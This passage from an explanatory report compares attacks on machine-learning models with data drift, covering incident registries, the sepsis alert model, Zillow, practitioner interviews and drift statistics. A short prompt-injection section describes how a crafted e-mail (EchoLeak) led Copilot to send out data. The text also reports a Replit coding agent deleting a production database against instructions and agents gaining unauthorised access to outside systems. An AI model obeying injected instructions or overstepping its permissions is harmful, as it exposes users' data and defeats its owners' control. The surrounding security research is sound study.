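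They suggest that the small share of vulnerable systems may help explain why so few incidents are known. This explanation fits poisoning better than evasion or model stealing, which were possible against about a third of the systems. For those two attacks, a better explanation is probably that attackers have other options. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised software suppliers, because these are cheaper and more reliable than attacks optimised against a particular model.

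### Incident records from 2022 to 2026

Collections of incidents are a second source of evidence, though also a selective one. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined published reports with cases they had gathered themselves and found only 32 AI security incidents. Many happened because established security or privacy practices had not been followed. This fits the open answers in the survey of 139, where ordinary security concerns outnumbered attacks on models. The two studies are not fully independent, since Grosse worked on both, as well as on the access survey and *Beyond Predictable Paths*.

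Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled a much larger collection for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, they searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability advisories, court records and the press, and merged duplicate reports, leaving 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. They noted how each event became public and whether a real party suffered a consequence.

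| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the supplier | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Well over half of the records describe something an attacker could do, with almost no documented victims. The events that harmed someone are split almost evenly between attacks (92) and failures without an attacker (87).

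That near-tie, however, depends on the registry including autonomous machines in the physical world as well as software agents. Kumar and colleagues' subset totals imply that all 44 records of such machines acting on their own are failures without an adversary. Among generative AI systems that took the harmful action themselves, harm from attacks in the wild is somewhat more common, with 44 records compared with 34 for harm without an adversary.

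None of these figures can show whether attacks or drift do harm more often. Kumar and colleagues have no category for drift, and a failure without an adversary can have many other causes. In one of their examples, from July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database after repeated instructions not to change anything. Nothing in that account suggests that the data had drifted. The registry also leaves out conventional classifiers that rank people or decide their eligibility for something such as a loan, and drift is a familiar danger for these models.

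Kumar and colleagues warn against reading their shares as rates, because they do not know how many agents ran without incident. A campaign with thousands of victims counts as one record, as does an event with a single victim. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first curator's labels, so the check does little to show whether two people working separately would have agreed.

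### What prompt injection and tools have changed

The 2023 access survey assumed that an attacker had to reach the model, its training data or its answers. Prompt injection weakens that assumption, because an attacker can leave instructions where an agent will read them without logging in or seeing the agent's answer. A company that allows no outside queries may therefore still be exposed if its agent reads text written by outsiders.

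In a working draft on AI security policy, Eric Rescorla, a security engineer who writes as ekr (2026), says that any third-party input can make an AI system's behaviour untrustworthy and that nobody knows how to secure agents completely. According to the draft, current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do.

Access to tools increases that damage. If someone evades the fraud classifier, a fraudulent purchase goes through. An agent that follows a hidden instruction can search a mailbox, find a confidential file and send it away, using permissions its owner gave it for other work. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that each step may look harmless, and that the fault may lie in how several components interact, even though each works as intended. It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether the user's request, a compromised tool or a poisoned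 document started the chain.

In June 2025, researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a crafted e-mail make the assistant send out data without the user clicking on anything in the e-mail. The paper describing it calls it a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues recorded it as a demonstration because they found no documented harm to a customer. Pustozerova and colleagues list similar flaws in Copilot Studio and GitHub Copilot. These cases establish that widely used products were open to attack, which most academic work on evasion could not show, but they do not establish that attackers often exploited the flaws.

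Pustozerova and colleagues still describe documented operational incidents as few relative to the volume of research. They also mention recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. These cases are neither attacks on a model nor drift, because the AI itself was the intruder. A count of all "AI security incidents" would mix them with both.

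### How quickly models lose accuracy

For drift, the most widely applicable measurement comes from simulated deployments. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four common types of model on 32 datasets, each covering several years. The types were ridge regression (a linear method), random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks. The models predicted delays at 15 US airports, the next day's closing price of 11 stocks, waiting times at four hospital clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel.

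For each simulated deployment, the researchers picked a random date, trained a model on the preceding year and tested it on data from a later date. They called the time since training the model's age. They then divided the mean squared error at that age by the error when the model was new:

E(age) = error at that age / error at training time

A value of 1 means no deterioration, and 2 means that the squared error has doubled. The study varied the start date and the age across 20,000 such simulations so that one unusual month would not decide the result. It used only datasets without abrupt changes and only models that predicted reasonably well at the start.

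Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the 128 pairings of model and dataset, or about 116. They give no threshold for how much worse a model had to become to count, so the figure may include small losses as well as large ones, and it is not the share of deployed models that fail. In a separate analysis, they treat a model as accurate while its error stays below twice the original value, but they do not say that they used this limit for the 91%.

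How much a doubling of squared error matters depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. The models started with an R² between 0.7 and 0.9, where R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. If the overall variation stays the same, doubling the squared error lowers an R² of 0.9 to 0.8, but lowers an R² of 0.7 to 0.4.

Although the sample covers four industries, 26 of its 32 datasets come from airports and stocks. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, as do delays at connected airports, so the 128 results are far from independent. All the models predicted quantities, so the study does not directly show how the accuracy of a classifier for fraud or pneumonia would change over time. No one retrained the models during the test, though many companies would.

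Some of the deterioration may occur because a random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, and so cannot predict a stock price higher than any in that data. If the price rises steadily for two years, the error of a forest trained on the first year will grow during the second, however well it fit the first. Vela and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it would fit the sudden failures they found in data with moderate, predictable growth.

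They conclude instead that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but not fully explain. Their evidence is that two models trained on the same data can age very differently. On one dataset, a neural network performed well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate. This result is useful, but the conclusion goes too far if drift means any change in the data. A fixed model's expected error depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers, so the error could not grow systematically with age if that distribution stayed the same. The experiment shows that the size of a visible change in the data is a poor guide to the damage, because the same change can greatly reduce one model's accuracy and have little effect on another's.

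Some errors, including those in predicting hospital waits and flight delays, rose and fell in a yearly cycle instead of continuing to grow, although the original data showed no obvious seasonal pattern. A team that tested such a model after six months might decide it needed replacing, but six months later find it almost as accurate as it was at the start.

The 2024 biomedical benchmark *Dyport* provides similar evidence from a narrow field, testing models that propose new scientific hypotheses. *Dyport* trained every model on data up to 2015, tested it on each year from 2016 to 2022, and found that all of them gradually got worse. This is to be expected of models that try to anticipate discoveries, and neither study measured whether anyone was harmed. The closest recent field measurement is the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues, which does not separate drift from other causes of worse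 output.

### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after a committee responsible for clinical AI decided to stop using it. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital records software, had developed the model, and many other American hospitals used it. Finlayson and colleagues report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that COVID-19 had changed the hospital's patients and altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, and that the model was raising false alerts.

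This was concept drift in the sense used here. A patient with a given temperature and heart rate was now less likely to have bacterial sepsis, because many patients with a different disease had similar signs. No attacker was involved, and the software had not changed.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) reports that total daily alerts rose by 43% around the arrival of the first COVID-19 cases, while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%. The number of alerts per patient therefore more than doubled (1.43 / 0.65 = 2.2). The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

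A count of alerts does not show how many were wrong. Some of the extra alerts were probably justified, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average, and COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis. The extra alerts still took up the time of staff who had very little to spare, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether patients suffered as a result.

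The model had also performed poorly before the pandemic. Another 2021 study led by Wong, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, examined admissions at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The pandemic made an already weak model harder to use, but drift does not account for all of its errors.

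### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell them. Its offers relied on forecasts of each home's price some months later. In November 2021, the company announced that it would close the programme, Zillow Offers, and cut about 25% of its workforce. It had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million in one quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected.

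On this account, drift appears to have harmed Zillow. American house prices rose unusually fast in early 2021 and then slowed, and a model trained on data from the rise could easily have predicted that it would continue.

But both people and the model set the offers. Press reports at the time said managers raised offers to buy more homes and catch up with Opendoor, a competitor in the same market that did not close its business. Zillow also had trouble finding enough workers to renovate its homes, so it held them for longer and faced more risk from falling prices. These facts point to business judgement as a cause, though they don't rule out the forecasts.

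To separate the model's errors from the managers' decisions, we would need each home's original forecast, purchase price and resale price. Suppose the model forecast a resale price of $400,000, managers raised the offer by $10,000 and the home sold for $380,000. The forecast was $20,000 too high, and the managers' decision added another $10,000 to the loss. Not all of the $20,000 would be due to drift, because house-price forecasts have errors in calm markets too. Without such figures for the whole programme, Zillow's losses are weak evidence of how much drift costs, though they are good evidence that forecasting errors can be expensive.

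### What the counts miss

An attack is recorded only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack and is willing to disclose it. Few organisations monitor their models for attacks, so many attacks could go unnoticed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that data leaks and privacy breaches already fit established incident-handling procedures, whereas there are no clear ways to detect and attribute model theft, manipulated inputs and attacks on a model's integrity. Companies may recognise data breaches more easily, which could partly explain why these breaches appear more common than attacks on models. The 2022 survey, for example, found six data breaches and five attacks on models.

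There is also no common way to report the incidents people notice. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposed a taxonomy of AI security incidents because practical standards for reporting and collecting them were missing. Legal duties will only partly solve this. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents only when certain harms occur, so a compromised system alone does not trigger the duty. The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act also allows providers to delete logs after six months, which may be too soon if an attacker has corrupted an agent's memory gradually.

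Publicity can distort the record in the other direction, because one busy researcher can make attacks look more common, while a company whose defences worked has little reason to announce it. Of the 336 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry that concern generative systems taking action, 75 came from a single website that publishes security research, and none of those 75 involved actual harm.

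Drift is hard to count, partly because an engineer who finds that a model has become less accurate will often retrain it and close the ticket as a bug without establishing what changed. That label is right if a temperature column switched units, but if customers changed their behaviour, a case of drift goes unrecorded. Neither event is likely to reach a public database, because a shop that loses a little money each week on bad recommendations has no single incident to report.

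People can also wrongly blame drift, which is a convenient explanation for a model that never worked well or for a manager's expensive decision. An attack can go unnoticed if people attribute its effects to drift without looking into the cause. Engineers often do not record why a model got worse, so even a complete list of repairs would not show how much harm drift had done.

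## How do organisational and privacy obstacles leave models exposed?

Companies often divide the work on a model among several teams, and no one may be responsible for checking whether the model still works or has been attacked. Most of the evidence comes from interviews about attacks, but the same division of work can hide drift. Privacy is another obstacle, because data protection law limits what old data a team may keep to compare with new data. For some companies, however, spending little on defence may be sensible.

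### Interviews about missing defences

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for about 80 minutes each to find out why companies so rarely defend their models. They recruited through Upwork, a freelancing website, and paid $89 per interview. The job offer did not mention security or privacy, so it should have attracted fewer people with a special interest in attacks than the survey of 139 practitioners did.

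Nearly half of the participants did not know about attacks on machine learning. Only one participant had implemented any defence against such attacks, and none monitored their models for them. Mink and colleagues attribute this to three groups of obstacles: little exposure to the subject, an inability to assess the risk, and the structure and goals of companies.

The interview research rarely states how many participants met each obstacle, since it aimed to identify the obstacles rather than measure how common they are. The participants were also fairly young, between 23 and 37. People who take jobs through Upwork may know less about a company's other teams than permanent staff do, so the interviews could exaggerate how isolated teams are.

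### Little exposure and misjudged risk

The participants mostly learned what their projects, employers and degrees required, and those requirements hardly ever included attacks on models. Security training at work covered things like not leaving passwords on sticky notes. Only one participant, a data scientist at a defence contractor, recalled a task that explicitly involved attacks on models. Three had come across the subject at university. Each could name a threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Others had heard of it by chance in podcasts or blog posts. Clients and managers set many of the requirements, and participants doubted that those clients and managers knew any more about attacks on models than they did.

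Some participants did not think the subject concerned them. One considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields", and another worried about data leaks but not about what a trained model might reveal.

Participants tested their models mostly for ordinary errors, and only one of the 21 had tested a model for weaknesses to attack before release. Another promised colleagues a treat if they could break a new model with any input they liked. This is a good way to find ordinary errors, such as a model failing on negative numbers, but it is unlikely to reveal a carefully calculated evasion attack.

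After release, some teams tracked accuracy, some waited for clients to complain, and several did not monitor their models. One participant worked for a contractor whose customers could query its models over the internet. The team occasionally compared its current data with data from a month earlier, a basic check for drift. But the participant believed evasion would require breaking into the company's internal systems, when ordinary queries can be enough. Another participant, who worked in banking, trusted the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models, although clients allowed to query a model might extract information about its training data. Both felt safe because they misunderstood the attacks, so their companies could not rely on them to estimate the risk.

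A 2020 survey of 83 practitioners, most of them in Europe, gives a slightly better impression (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021, *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*). Monitoring a deployed model's inputs was among the familiar measures that up to half of respondents had put in place. But 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks on the questionnaire, even with a short explanation of each. The two studies are compatible, because a team can monitor its inputs for errors without looking for an attacker.

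### How the division of work leaves a gap

Poisoning is hard to stop when teams work separately. An attacker tampers with data that one team collects, another team trains a model on it, and the harm appears only once the model is in use. Somebody has to catch the problem during collection or training, but the people who see the model's wrong answers may do neither job. In interviews by Mink and colleagues, a data engineer knew little about the models that would use the data, while data scientists did not know how others had gathered or protected the data they received. Several treated the data as safe because it came from inside the company. One participant had never worked on a project with the company's security team.

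When nobody has been assigned to protect models, each team can reasonably assume that another team is responsible. Participants variously assigned the task to security programmers, IT staff, web developers and the company's owner. At an online shop, for example, the data scientists might leave attacks to the security team, while the security team regards the model as the data scientists' product. Both teams could do everything their managers ask and still leave the model unprotected. One participant had removed private information from a dataset without being asked, but a company that depends on such initiative loses that protection when the employee leaves.

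Boenisch and colleagues found that in most cases one person, a group or a designated expert took care of model security. Cases in which nobody did occurred in companies of all sizes. The situation that Mink and colleagues found in their interviews may therefore be worse than usual, though even a person responsible for security may not know about attacks on models.

Deadlines discourage work on security because clients are waiting for the model and usually have not asked for a defence. One participant said that short projects left "no time nor energy" for security. Adding a defence takes longer than installing a tool because engineers must first learn which attacks apply to their system. Many participants said they would look for a ready-made defence in the software they already used. None knew of one, although several collections of such tools existed.

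Accuracy targets can discourage teams from installing defences, because some defences make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. If a defence lowered the fraud classifier's accuracy from 94.5% to 93.5%, the model would make ten more mistakes in every 1,000 cases, even if nobody attacked it. The team's accuracy figures would get worse, and they would not show any attack that the defence prevented. One participant said that a bank would refuse to lose accuracy because it would lose money. Another thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could ruin the whole project.

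These obstacles also make drift harder to catch, because separate teams may not tell each other when the data change, and checking an old model does not help a team meet the deadline for a new one. Drift often lowers accuracy, so accuracy targets should help if teams have to keep meeting them after release. But a team that has to meet its target only once, on past data before release, can move on to the next project while the model gets worse.

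### When another team changes a field

The effect of such divisions on data was known long before these interviews. In 2015, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, described what they had learned from running such systems at Google. Technical debt is the extra work engineers face later when they take shortcuts to finish software quickly. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning is especially prone to it because a model depends on data as well as code, and engineers have fewer tools for tracing where data are used. If a programmer deletes a function that another program needs, the software that builds the program will usually report an error, but a model will keep using a column of numbers after someone changes what the numbers mean.

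When one team corrects an error in its data, it can harm another team's model that was trained on the uncorrected data. Suppose a team at an online shop gives each customer's device a risk score, and a bug makes every score 20 points too high. The shop's fraud model learns from these scores that fraud becomes likely above 70, which corresponds to a true score of 50. The team then fixes the bug. A device with a true score of 60 used to be scored 80 but is now scored 60, so the model lets its purchases through.

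The change can remain hidden for weeks. The team that fixed the bug confirms that its own software works, but may not know that the fraud model uses its scores. The model's owners see nothing odd in a score of 60, because many devices had that score before. They may notice that the model is flagging fewer purchases, but a drop in fraud could also explain that. They learn that the model is missing more cases only when notices of fraud arrive from outside, and they may then blame a change in the fraudsters' behaviour. By the definitions used here, this is a data quality fault, even though a bug fix caused it.

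Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that moves from old product numbers to new ones and leaves both in the model as features. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, although the model still relies on them for some products. Retraining a model may also disrupt systems that its owners do not know exist, if colleagues have started to use its predictions without telling them.

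They suggest keeping a fixed copy of a feature until the team has tested the new version, though the copy may go out of date and somebody has to maintain it. They also recommend passing on alerts about a data source to the systems that control the model, and rewarding people for better monitoring as much as for better accuracy. All this comes from experience at one company, so it shows how the problem arises but not how often.

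Six years later, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) provided some evidence of how common such problems are in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. They interviewed 53 practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States who worked on high-stakes uses of AI, such as cancer detection and loans. They defined a data cascade as a series of compounding events in which problems with data cause harm later on. They put the prevalence of data cascades at 92% and described them as invisible and delayed, but often avoidable. They blamed conventional practices that undervalue data quality.

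Poor data collection can start a cascade before a model is trained, so the 92% figure does not show how many models drift harmed. The finding does suggest that the delay in the device-score example is typical. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, from Google Research, adds that data work often involves database, legal or licensing teams, so a change may begin with people who have never seen the model.

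### What has improved since

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Responsible AI covers work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related aims. In studies published before 2023, this work usually depended on individuals who cared about it. More recent studies describe specialised jobs, regular procedures and companies that adapt public tools to their own needs. Some employers include records of continuous model evaluation in staff performance targets, which is close to what Sculley and colleagues had recommended.

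More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners lacked staff, time and money, especially at start-ups. Responsibility for documentation was sometimes unclear, especially when a product combined models, data and services from several suppliers. Teams that fail to tell each other about a change may then work for different companies. For example, the developer of a general-purpose model may not see how a customer uses it, and the customer may not know how the developer built it.

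We should be careful with the figure of 120 because it counts papers rather than companies, and researchers may prefer to study places where something has gone wrong. Most of the papers concern predictive rather than generative systems, and only nine included participants from Asia. The review was not about drift, and companies may look after a model's accuracy better than its fairness because accuracy affects their income. Still, many studies with different methods report the same lack of priority, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed.

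### Privacy limits on monitoring

Privacy is a common worry among practitioners, and Deng and colleagues found that it came first in all four surveys that compared it with other aims of responsible AI. Privacy also restricts how a team can address its other worries. To measure whether the fraud classifier still works, the team needs the features of each purchase, the model's score, the label that arrives later, and something that connects the three, such as an order number. To detect a change, it also needs reference data from an earlier period. In a hospital, the equivalent records would include patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

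The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers information about identifiable people. A company must have a specific purpose and a legal basis for using such data. It may collect only what that purpose requires and keep the data in identifiable form only as long as necessary. The GDPR does not ban monitoring, but it sets no fixed retention period, so each company must decide how long it can justify keeping its records. Last year's purchases are useful as reference data, but the shop may have no other reason to keep them. Companies must also protect the data from unauthorised access, so the engineer who receives an alert may not be allowed to open the records that triggered it.

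Every healthcare study in the review by Deng and colleagues reported that privacy and compliance rules made it difficult for developers to share internal data with clinicians. This could make drift much harder to explain. When COVID-19 changed what a fever meant for the sepsis model at Michigan, a statistician could see that alerts had increased, but explaining the increase required medical knowledge.

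Boenisch and colleagues asked how the GDPR had affected practitioners' work and analysed the answers of the 64 respondents who worked in the EU. Most reported no change in their machine learning. Those who worked with personal data reported more change than those whose data did not concern people, but still not much. The changes they described were mostly to general procedures, such as safer storage, anonymisation, collecting less data and writing more documentation. Only a few mentioned changes to their models, including one who could no longer use many of the features they had used before.

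Respondents were most often unsure about the right to be forgotten, which allows people in certain circumstances to have their data deleted. One thought it contradicted the GDPR's requirement that companies store only the data they need, because a company would have to keep a link to a person's identity to know which records to delete. Under Article 11, however, a company that no longer needs to identify people for its own purposes does not have to keep identifying information just to comply with the regulation, so at least part of the respondent's uncertainty came from not knowing the law.

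Others left the matter to their cloud provider. One said that, because of the GDPR, they had "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service. Another hoped that the default settings would be secure enough. Boenisch and colleagues did not ask how the GDPR affected monitoring, and they ran their survey only two years after it took effect. The survey shows that practitioners were unsure what they could do with personal data, which might make them cautious about keeping records. It does not show that the GDPR stopped anyone from monitoring a model.

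Security is also a reason to store less data. Mink and colleagues warn that monitoring the queries sent to a model can itself create privacy risks. A hospital that stores every query to detect misuse creates another copy of its patients' data that someone could steal. Ordinary data breaches seem to be at least as common as attacks on models, so the log could be a greater danger than the attack it was meant to detect.

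### What the workarounds lose

A team can reduce these risks by keeping a summary or a part of its data. Each method makes some changes harder to see.

| What the team keeps | What it can still do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A daily histogram of each feature | See a shift in a single feature | Combinations of features, changes within a bar, the link to correct answers |
| Full records for a short time, then totals | Measure performance from early labels | Late labels, and the chance to ask new questions |
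| A small random sample of full records | Inspect cases and study combinations | Most of the rare cases |
| Full records with codes instead of names | Match predictions with later labels | Little information, but the GDPR still applies |
| Histograms with random noise | See large shifts | Small shifts and small groups |

A histogram counts how many values fall into each of several ranges. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 orders a day, half from phones and half from computers, and sends half of them abroad. In June, device and destination are unrelated, so 250 of the daily phone orders go abroad. In July, all 500 phone orders go abroad and no computer orders do. This is a large change and possibly a sign of fraud, but the histograms for device and destination are the same in both months.

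The team could count pairs of features instead. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, and if each feature has ten ranges, each pair needs a table of 100 cells. The day's 1,000 purchases would average ten per cell, so many cells would probably hold only one or two. A cell with one customer in it can reveal something about that customer, which is what the team was trying to avoid. Wide ranges can instead hide changes in behaviour. If the lowest range for purchase amounts runs from €0 to €50, a fraudster who switches from purchases of €45 to purchases of €10 will not change the histogram.

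Deleting records early can make a model look better than it is. When fraud is at 2%, the fraud classifier catches 18 of the 20 frauds in every 1,000 cases. Investigators confirm those 18 within days, but the shop learns of the two missed frauds from outside notices that arrive after a month. If the shop deletes its records after two weeks and can no longer match the notices to them, it will know only of the 18 frauds the model caught and will measure the model's success rate as 100% instead of 90%. If drift later causes the model to miss ten frauds, the measured rate could still be 100%.

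A random sample keeps the combinations and, if the team stores it for long enough, the late labels. But a 1% sample of the same shop's purchases contains only ten purchases a day and, on average, one fraud every five days, so it would take months to gather enough frauds to tell whether their nature had changed. Replacing names with codes loses much less information, but the GDPR still treats the records as personal data if someone can link the codes back to people.

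Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell much about whether a particular person is in the data. Noise that typically changes a count by about ten hardly affects a count of 500, but a count of 20 might appear as 10 or 30, which is too unreliable to show whether a small group of customers has doubled. The method also requires specialist knowledge, and most of the practitioners Boenisch and colleagues surveyed did not know of it.

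The best method depends on which change the team most needs to catch. Histograms are probably enough to notice that a temperature column has switched units, but they cannot show concept drift by themselves because they don't link inputs to correct answers.

### When spending little is reasonable

Leaving a model undefended can be a reasonable choice rather than an organisational failure, because a defence is worth buying only if it saves more than it costs, and many companies have little to fear from attacks. In the earlier survey of access, for example, outsiders could seldom reach the training data. Some respondents to Boenisch and colleagues gave similar reasons for knowing little about security. One had not yet worked with sensitive data, and another built systems for research, not production.

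If an attack would cost a company $1 million and has a 2% chance of happening in a given year, a defence that halves that chance saves $10,000 a year on average (0.01 × $1 million). The participant at the defence contractor told Mink and colleagues that proper protection takes three or four experts and "millions of dollars a year". That expense may be justified in military intelligence, where this participant saw attacks "all the time", but it would make no sense for the company in this example. On this view, the pressure to meet deadlines and accuracy targets reflects what customers want.

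The argument assumes that companies know their risk, but the interviews give reason to doubt that many do. Staff at the bank and at the contractor whose models were publicly accessible misunderstood who could carry out the attack, so neither company had weighed the danger and decided to accept it. Some of the harm may also fall on people outside the company. If a hospital's model reveals who was a patient there, it can harm those patients even if the hospital is unaffected.

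Boenisch and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the idea that practitioners match their efforts to the danger. On a scale from 0 to 1, knowledge of attacks and defences averaged 0.35 among respondents whose data related directly to individuals and 0.32 among those whose data did not concern people, a difference that chance could easily explain. Respondents who considered security important did not know noticeably more about it either. These results are only weak evidence against the idea, because the sample was small and knowledge is not the same as spending.

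A company with little exposure to attackers can still lose money to drift. Suppose the same company has a 40% chance each year of drift that would cost it $50,000, and that simple monitoring would catch it early enough to prevent half of the loss. Monitoring would then save $10,000 a year on average, as much as the defence against attacks, and it may need only part of one engineer's time. The figures are invented, but frequent modest losses can justify as much spending as a rare disaster.

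Mink and colleagues recommend that companies start with lightweight monitoring, rather than calling for all of them to install defences. Monitoring need not reduce a model's accuracy, and it can show whether anything more is necessary. The contractor whose team already compared each month's data with the last would need to change little, although it would also have to monitor who was querying its models and how.

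## How is a change in the data detected?

Monitoring software detects changes mainly by checking each new record against fixed rules and by comparing a batch of recent records with reference data, an earlier sample such as the training set. The rules catch many data quality faults, while statistical comparison can reveal a change even if every record looks valid. Neither method needs labels (the correct answers), which helps when labels arrive late. Whether the software raises an alarm depends not only on how much the data have changed, but also on how many records and features a team tests and which earlier period it uses as a reference.

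### Schema and range checks

A schema lists the columns a dataset should have and the type of value each should hold. Before a batch reaches the model, software can check that no column is missing, that amounts are numbers, that dates have the right format and that few cells are empty. A range check also limits the values. Leest and colleagues, who reviewed 94 studies of monitoring, give the examples of an age below 100 and weekly website activity of at most 168 hours, the number of hours in a week. A rule can also link two columns, for instance by requiring a state whenever the country is the US.

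Checks for wrong formats, missing values and corrupted data need few resources, and a failed check usually shows which column is at fault. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that these problems can come from bugs in the pipeline or from a failure to set any limits on the inputs.

A fault can pass every check if the wrong values are plausible. Suppose a temperature column switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the range check allows values from −40 to 60. A reading of 20°C becomes 68 and fails, but 10°C becomes 50 and passes, so a whole batch from a cold week could get through. The corrected device scores in the previous section would also pass, because 60 is as valid a score as 80. Rules can also reject good data. The age limit, for example, would reject a customer aged 101. To find faults that produce only valid values, a team has to look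 at how common each value has become.

### Comparing one feature with its past

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether the people a credit model scores still resemble those in its training data. The user divides a feature into bins, which may be ranges of a number or categories. If r is the share of reference cases in a bin and c is the share of current cases, then

PSI = Σ (c − r) × ln(c / r)

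where Σ means adding up the results for all bins. By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, these limits ignore both the number of cases and the number of bins, although chance affects the PSI more when there are few cases or many bins. With 50 cases in ten equal bins, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.25 roughly one time in five. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one sample but not in the other.

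Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem of empty bins by comparing each sample with the average of the two. If m = (c + r) / 2, then

JS = ½ Σ c × ln(c / m) + ½ Σ r × ln(r / m)

The result is 0 for identical shares and about 0.69 for samples that have no bin in common. Some software uses a base-2 logarithm, which makes the maximum 1, or reports the square root, so a threshold copied from another tool may be wrong. Like the PSI, the measure does not detect changes within a bin.

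The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every value z, it takes the share of cases at or below z in each sample, F(z), and finds the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_reference(z) − F_current(z)|

D and the sample sizes determine a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. To be significant at the 5% level, D must exceed about 0.19 with 100 cases in each sample, but only about 0.006 with 100,000 in each.

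The KS test requires ordered values, so it suits ages and amounts but not categories such as the channel through which a customer applied for a loan. It is also weak at detecting changes in extreme values. If very large purchases rise from 0.1% to 0.5% of all orders, D may be only 0.004, although these purchases could matter most for fraud.

For categories or bins, a chi-squared test compares the observed number of cases in each bin, O, with the number expected if nothing had changed, E:

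X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

### A worked example

Suppose small, medium and large orders made up 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of a shop's orders in the reference period and now make up 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The population stability index (PSI) is −0.1 × ln(0.8) + 0 + 0.1 × ln(1.5), or about 0.063, which is below the usual warning threshold of 0.1.

In a chi-squared test on 100 current orders, the expected counts are 50, 30 and 20, and the observed counts are 40, 30 and 30. The test statistic X² is therefore 100/50 + 0 + 100/20 = 7, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. With 100,000 orders in the same proportions, X² is 7,000 and the p-value is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰.

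| Measure | 100 orders | 100,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Largest gap, D | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chi-squared p-value | 0.03 | practically 0 |

The change is the same size in both columns, and only the evidence against chance is stronger in one of them. A tiny p-value therefore shows that a change is real but doesn't measure its importance. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose clients go from 50% to 50.5% men. With 100,000 clients, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the bank would reject the hypothesis of stability at any usual significance level, though hardly anyone would rebuild a model because of this change. Its PSI is about 0.0001. Some banks score millions of customers a month, so they could find "significant" changes of this kind all the time.

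The calculation of the p-value of 0.03 also treats the reference shares as exact. If they were estimated from a sample of only 100 orders, a chi-squared test comparing the two samples would give a p-value of about 0.21. Keeping a small reference sample to save space therefore makes real changes harder to detect.

A PSI below 0.1 does not prove that a change is unimportant either, since large orders have become 50% more common. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose another measure that does not depend on sample size, a weighted average of the change in each bin relative to its usual spread. They suggest treating values above 0.1 as practically significant. The shop's value is 0.15, so the change is significant by this rule but not by the PSI rule. They also suggest reporting the overlap between the two periods, which is 90% here and easy to explain to a manager. No formula can determine how large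 a change must be to matter, because that depends on how the change affects the model.

### Two hundred features a day

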